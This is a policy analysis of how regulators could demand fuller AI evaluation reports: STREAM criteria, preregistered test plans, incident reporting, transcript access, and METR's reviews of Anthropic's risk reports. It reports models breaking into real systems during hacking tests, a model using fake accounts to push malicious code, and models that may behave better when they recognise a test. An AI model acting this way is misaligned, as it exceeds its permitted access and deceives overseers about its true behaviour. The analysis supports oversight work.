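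Only the legislature can make most of these changes. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Before voting on a new definition, legislators could test it against the known incidents from 2026, including the early signs at OpenAI in May and the Medicare breach. They could also ask developers for a confidential list of the past year's less serious escapes and intrusions, to see how many reports the definition would produce and whether the Office of Emergency Services has enough staff to read them.

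## Which lessons carry over to reports on AI model evaluations

The history of the car and drug regimes suggests five rules for reports on AI model evaluations. Regulators should not rely on a single rate that the company defines. Companies should report near misses and incidents during testing, register their test plans in advance, and give the regulator the underlying records. Regulators should also check reports against a second source and penalise false ones. All five rules would improve on SB 53, which requires only a summary of test results. The last would be the hardest to apply, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

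### Several measures instead of one score

California's disengagement rates depended on where companies drove and what they counted. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, depends on similar choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, and replaced its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The new version was probably a better test, but a reader who compared the o3 score with published multiple-choice results could underestimate the model.

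A useful report would cover several tests of the same danger and give, for each one, the number of questions, the marking method, the margin of error and a comparison, such as human experts' scores. Developers could still game such a report by training a model on similar questions, or by adding easy tests so that one worrying result looks like an exception.

The main argument for a single score is that it allows a clear threshold. Without one, if a model exceeds the danger threshold on two tests out of five, someone has to decide what that means, and the developer has an interest in the answer. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to state in advance how they will combine the results.

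### Choosing one result out of six

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. Testers might ask each question only once, or they might strengthen elicitation by giving the model search tools, expert instructions and several attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of solving it at least once in five attempts. A criminal who can recognise a correct answer would get the same benefit from repeated attempts.

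Suppose a developer has a 200-question test on laboratory problems and decides that a score below 60% means the model lacks the dangerous skill. The developer tests three versions of the model with both kinds of elicitation.

| Version tested | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 38% | 52% |
| Near-final version, safeguards off | 51% | 68% |
| Release version, safeguards on | 44% | 57% |

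The developer reports only that its model scored 44%, well below the threshold. The score is accurate and comes from the version it is about to release. But anyone who gets around the safeguards may have something closer to the near-final version, which scored 68% with strong elicitation. Even the 57% is not reassuring, because the 95% margin of error on 200 questions is about seven percentage points.

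STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, would reveal much of this. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, and reviewers score each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Required field | What it would reveal in the example | In STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested | The score came from the release version | Yes |
| Safeguards active during the test | Refusals may have lowered the score | Yes |
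| Elicitation methods | The model had one attempt and no tools | Yes |
| Results under other conditions | At least one other score | Yes |
| Threshold, and whether it was set before the test | Whether the developer chose 60% after seeing the results | Yes |
| Every combination of version and elicitation tested | All six scores | No |

The last field is the most important. Without it, the developer could describe the 44% result in full, add the early version's 38% as its alternative condition, and omit the 68%.

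Regulators also need results with and without safeguards, because they can't assume which will be higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score better than those without, perhaps because the training that removes a model's refusals also makes it less capable.

STREAM is a standard created because model reports frequently omit basic details of method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed, with STREAM. The reports make a good baseline because the developers could not have written them to suit the standard. Repeating the comparison with 2026 reports would show whether disclosure has improved.

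The STREAM standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. A high score would not mean that the test was good or that the model is safe.

### Registering the plan before the run

In a registered plan, the developer would list the model versions it will test, the elicitation methods, the threshold, and what it will do if a model crosses that threshold. An outside body would keep a dated copy. STREAM's criteria already include whether developers set thresholds before the test and registered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong.

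Registration would have to work differently than it does for drug trials, because a drug company wants to report its most impressive result, while an AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities wants to report its lowest score. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one method that works, so the registered plan should normally make the highest score the main result.

But that rule can produce false alarms. Suppose a model's true score is 55%, below the 60% threshold, and the developer tests it 20 times, with 200 new questions each time. The chance that at least one result reaches 60% is more than 80%. The developer should therefore repeat the test with new questions, using the method that gave the highest score, before anyone draws a conclusion.

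Developers could game registration by registering vague plans, as some trial sponsors do, or by raising a threshold before the next model reaches it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on "updated" thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates can be sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them. A public registry would let outsiders check whether a developer changed a threshold before or after seeing a model's results.

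The best objection to registration is that testers learn as they work. If they discover a better way to elicit a skill during testing, a rigid plan could keep them from using it and lead them to underestimate the danger. Regulators could let developers add tests at any time, provided they label the additions and still report every planned test.

### Incidents inside a test

SB 53 didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in, partly because nobody was hurt. Anthropic has described four similar incidents, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built all four tests. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real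 internet.

A broader reporting rule could have covered the faulty connection even if Claude had not broken into anything. The report would give the dates of the event and its discovery, the model version, the safeguards that failed and any outside systems the model reached. The rule should also apply to outside testers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

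Developers could avoid a duty to report incidents by not looking for them, or by describing unexpected behaviour as part of the test. They could also report far too much, as drug companies did with urgent safety reports. Safety tests are often meant to produce misbehaviour, so a rule that covered all of it would overwhelm officials with ordinary test results.

A narrower trigger would be any event in which a model reaches something outside its test environment or a safeguard meant to contain it fails. This would have covered the early signs at OpenAI in May. It would leave out attempts to deceive testers by a model that stays inside the environment, which belong in the evaluation report.

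### Giving regulators the records

The most useful records of an AI test are the transcripts, which show what testers asked, what the model wrote and which tools it used. A regulator would also need an index of every test run, so it could tell whether transcripts were missing.

Anthropic found its fourth incident because an outside research group, METR, was going to see the records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the first search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

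Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The main problem with this rule is that no state office could read 481 million transcripts. Random sampling wouldn't help much with rare events. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Officials would need to search for particular signs, probably with AI, and a developer could exploit this by handing over everything in a format that is hard to search.

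The regulator could require developers to keep the transcripts for several years and run the searches it specifies, rather than hold them all itself. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but officials would have to trust the developer's search unless they could repeat it on the developer's systems.

### What happened when METR checked Anthropic's reports

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the closest thing to a trial of outside checking. In one part of its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) compared that argument with the evidence in the internal version of the report.

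Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. A safety conclusion based mainly on limited ability becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

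The material that Anthropic withheld from the public did not change METR's overall conclusion about the risk, but some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could therefore have agreed with that conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback changed none of METR's conclusions. A veto still makes a series of favourable reviews hard to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the developer blocked an unfavourable one.

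METR had much better access for its next two publications. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

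METR's greater access did not result in more public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted material. Outsiders could read those conclusions but couldn't properly check the evidence for them, which is a good reason to give a regulator the full version.

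In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, which it said did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers another report from the same period, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

Other developers have also given METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment that METR describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR cannot compel a company to take part, order it to fix a problem or stop it from releasing a model.

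Regulators could add those powers and require evaluation reports to include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Each report should also state what outside reviewers saw, what the developer withheld from them and where they disagreed. Without such rules, a developer can choose a sympathetic reviewer or limit what the reviewer may examine.

Penalties for false reports could make developers less candid, since a company that writes more gives prosecutors more statements to challenge. A regulator could avoid much of this by punishing missing test runs and false facts, but not honest, mistaken predictions about risk. The regulator could usually prove that a company left out a test run without proving why, much as California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits before anyone had established intent.

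### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests, used the full emissions controls during them, and reduced those controls on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that portable equipment carried in the cars had measured nitrogen oxide emissions far above the legal limit during driving. Repeating the official laboratory test would have kept producing reassuring results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

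An AI model could produce a similar gap between test and reality without any engineer planning it, because it may behave more cautiously if it recognises that a task is artificial. The developer could then report the result honestly and still mislead the regulator, so a penalty for false reports would not help.

Researchers disagree about how much models' ability to recognise tests affects the results. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Claude Mythos 5, the model that used the fake accounts, was the most aggressive they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A regulator who saw only the newer models' better results could not tell which explanation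 was right.

Models may also mistake reality for a test. In the four hacking incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but the systems it broke into were real.

The closest equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road is to compare how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Developers could search records of ordinary use for the same kinds of misconduct they test for and report both rates. This would work best for fairly common behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. It would reveal much less about rare and catastrophic behaviour, and the regulator would have to protect users' privacy. The task is also harder than it was for the people who investigated Volkswagen, because they knew exactly which gas to measure.

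### No agreed measure, little time and dangerous details

Drug researchers can count deaths and road safety agencies can count crashes, but AI researchers have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it's hard to tell whether models have just learned to game the benchmarks.

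This is a strong argument against relying on an auditor's certificate that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against disclosure, since researchers can't develop better measures without evidence. The problem is also less severe for some dangers. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemical and biological tests partly because experts seemed to agree more about the thresholds there. Regulators could begin with detailed requirements for those tests. For loss of control, they could ask for fuller records and set fewer fixed thresholds.

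Speed is another difference. A drug company may run trials for years, but AI developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules. METR published its reviews of the August report 14 and 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models it assessed in November. STREAM asks developers to state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. A regulator could set a minimum time, though this might delay a harmless update. It could instead require a full review only when a model is considerably more capable than its predecessor, and a shorter report for other releases.

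Publishing test results can also be dangerous. A sample question about modifying a virus might help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave such details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This would make it harder to use danger as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result, as long as the body receives everything the developer withheld. The FDA's confidential files show that a regulator can use detailed test data without publishing them.

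### Who would do the checking, and who would pay

California has passed two laws meant to create a supply of outside checkers. The governor describes SB 813 as a framework for "independent verification organizations" and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors. An executive order directed agencies to implement both quickly.

The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered in July would create a seven-member commission to write audit standards. Two members would come from AI businesses, and the others would include an academic, a workers' representative and the attorney general or a deputy. A minimum standard would cover compliance with state law, and an advanced standard would identify systems that go well beyond it. The commission would also develop procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts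 of interest.

Neither bill, as the committees described them, required an AI developer to hire an auditor. AB 1405 applied only to audits that another state law requires, and according to the committee's 2026 analysis, California had not yet required independent audits of AI. Failing to meet an SB 813 standard would not by itself make a company liable. The two measures will therefore do little to check frontier models unless the legislature adopts the governor's November recommendation to require independent testing.

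AB 1405's rule on paying auditors was fairly conventional. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed barred an auditor from having a financial interest in the company it audits, apart from its audit fee. The developer could therefore choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on its client, even if it owns no shares in it.

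The bill contained several safeguards against this. Auditors could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed them in the previous year. They also could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation, though the word "knowingly" would make it hard to punish a careless auditor. The state would collect complaints about misconduct.

The employment rule would probably matter a lot in such a small field. For instance, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists one contributor who has since moved to Anthropic and another who has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean a reviewer may be assessing a future employer.

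The more serious weakness for a regulator is that, under the 2025 text, the auditor sent its report to the audited company. The auditor could disclose confidential information in response to an official inquiry but, as with a subpoena, officials would first have to know what to ask about. A simple improvement would be to send every required audit of a frontier model to the state as well.

Anthropic has proposed stronger terms. The framework it released in June 2026 would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, then publish a review stating any disagreement. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely. METR did not have that freedom with its October review, which Anthropic could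 veto.

Industry groups think compulsory audits are premature. The Business Software Alliance told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. SB 813 is meant to supply the standards, but it can't quickly produce enough people who can elicit a frontier model's abilities. California could start with the few largest developers, charge them a fee and use the money to pay state-assigned auditors. The developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor would no longer depend on the company it audits for its next job.

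### Testing the rules on real evaluations

A regulator could find out how much selective reporting matters by choosing 50 published test results at random and asking each developer for every related run. A complete list of runs should become compulsory if the published scores were often far below the highest ones, but would add little if they were usually close. An independent team could then repeat some of the tests with stronger elicitation to find out whether the developers had also missed abilities.

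California could test its payment rules in a similar way. It could randomly assign some required audits to auditors chosen by the developer and others to auditors chosen and paid by the state, then have a separate team re-examine a sample from both groups. If the developers' auditors missed more problems, the state should choose and pay the auditors itself. If both groups did equally well, it could let developers keep hiring them and spend its money on more checks.

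Measuring how much a model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the results is harder. Evaluators could give the same model matching tasks in an obviously artificial test, a realistic test and, for harmless tasks, ordinary use. If its behaviour was similar in all three, regulators could put more trust in test results. If it behaved noticeably better in the artificial test, they should give more weight to records of real use when deciding whether a model is safe to release more widely.
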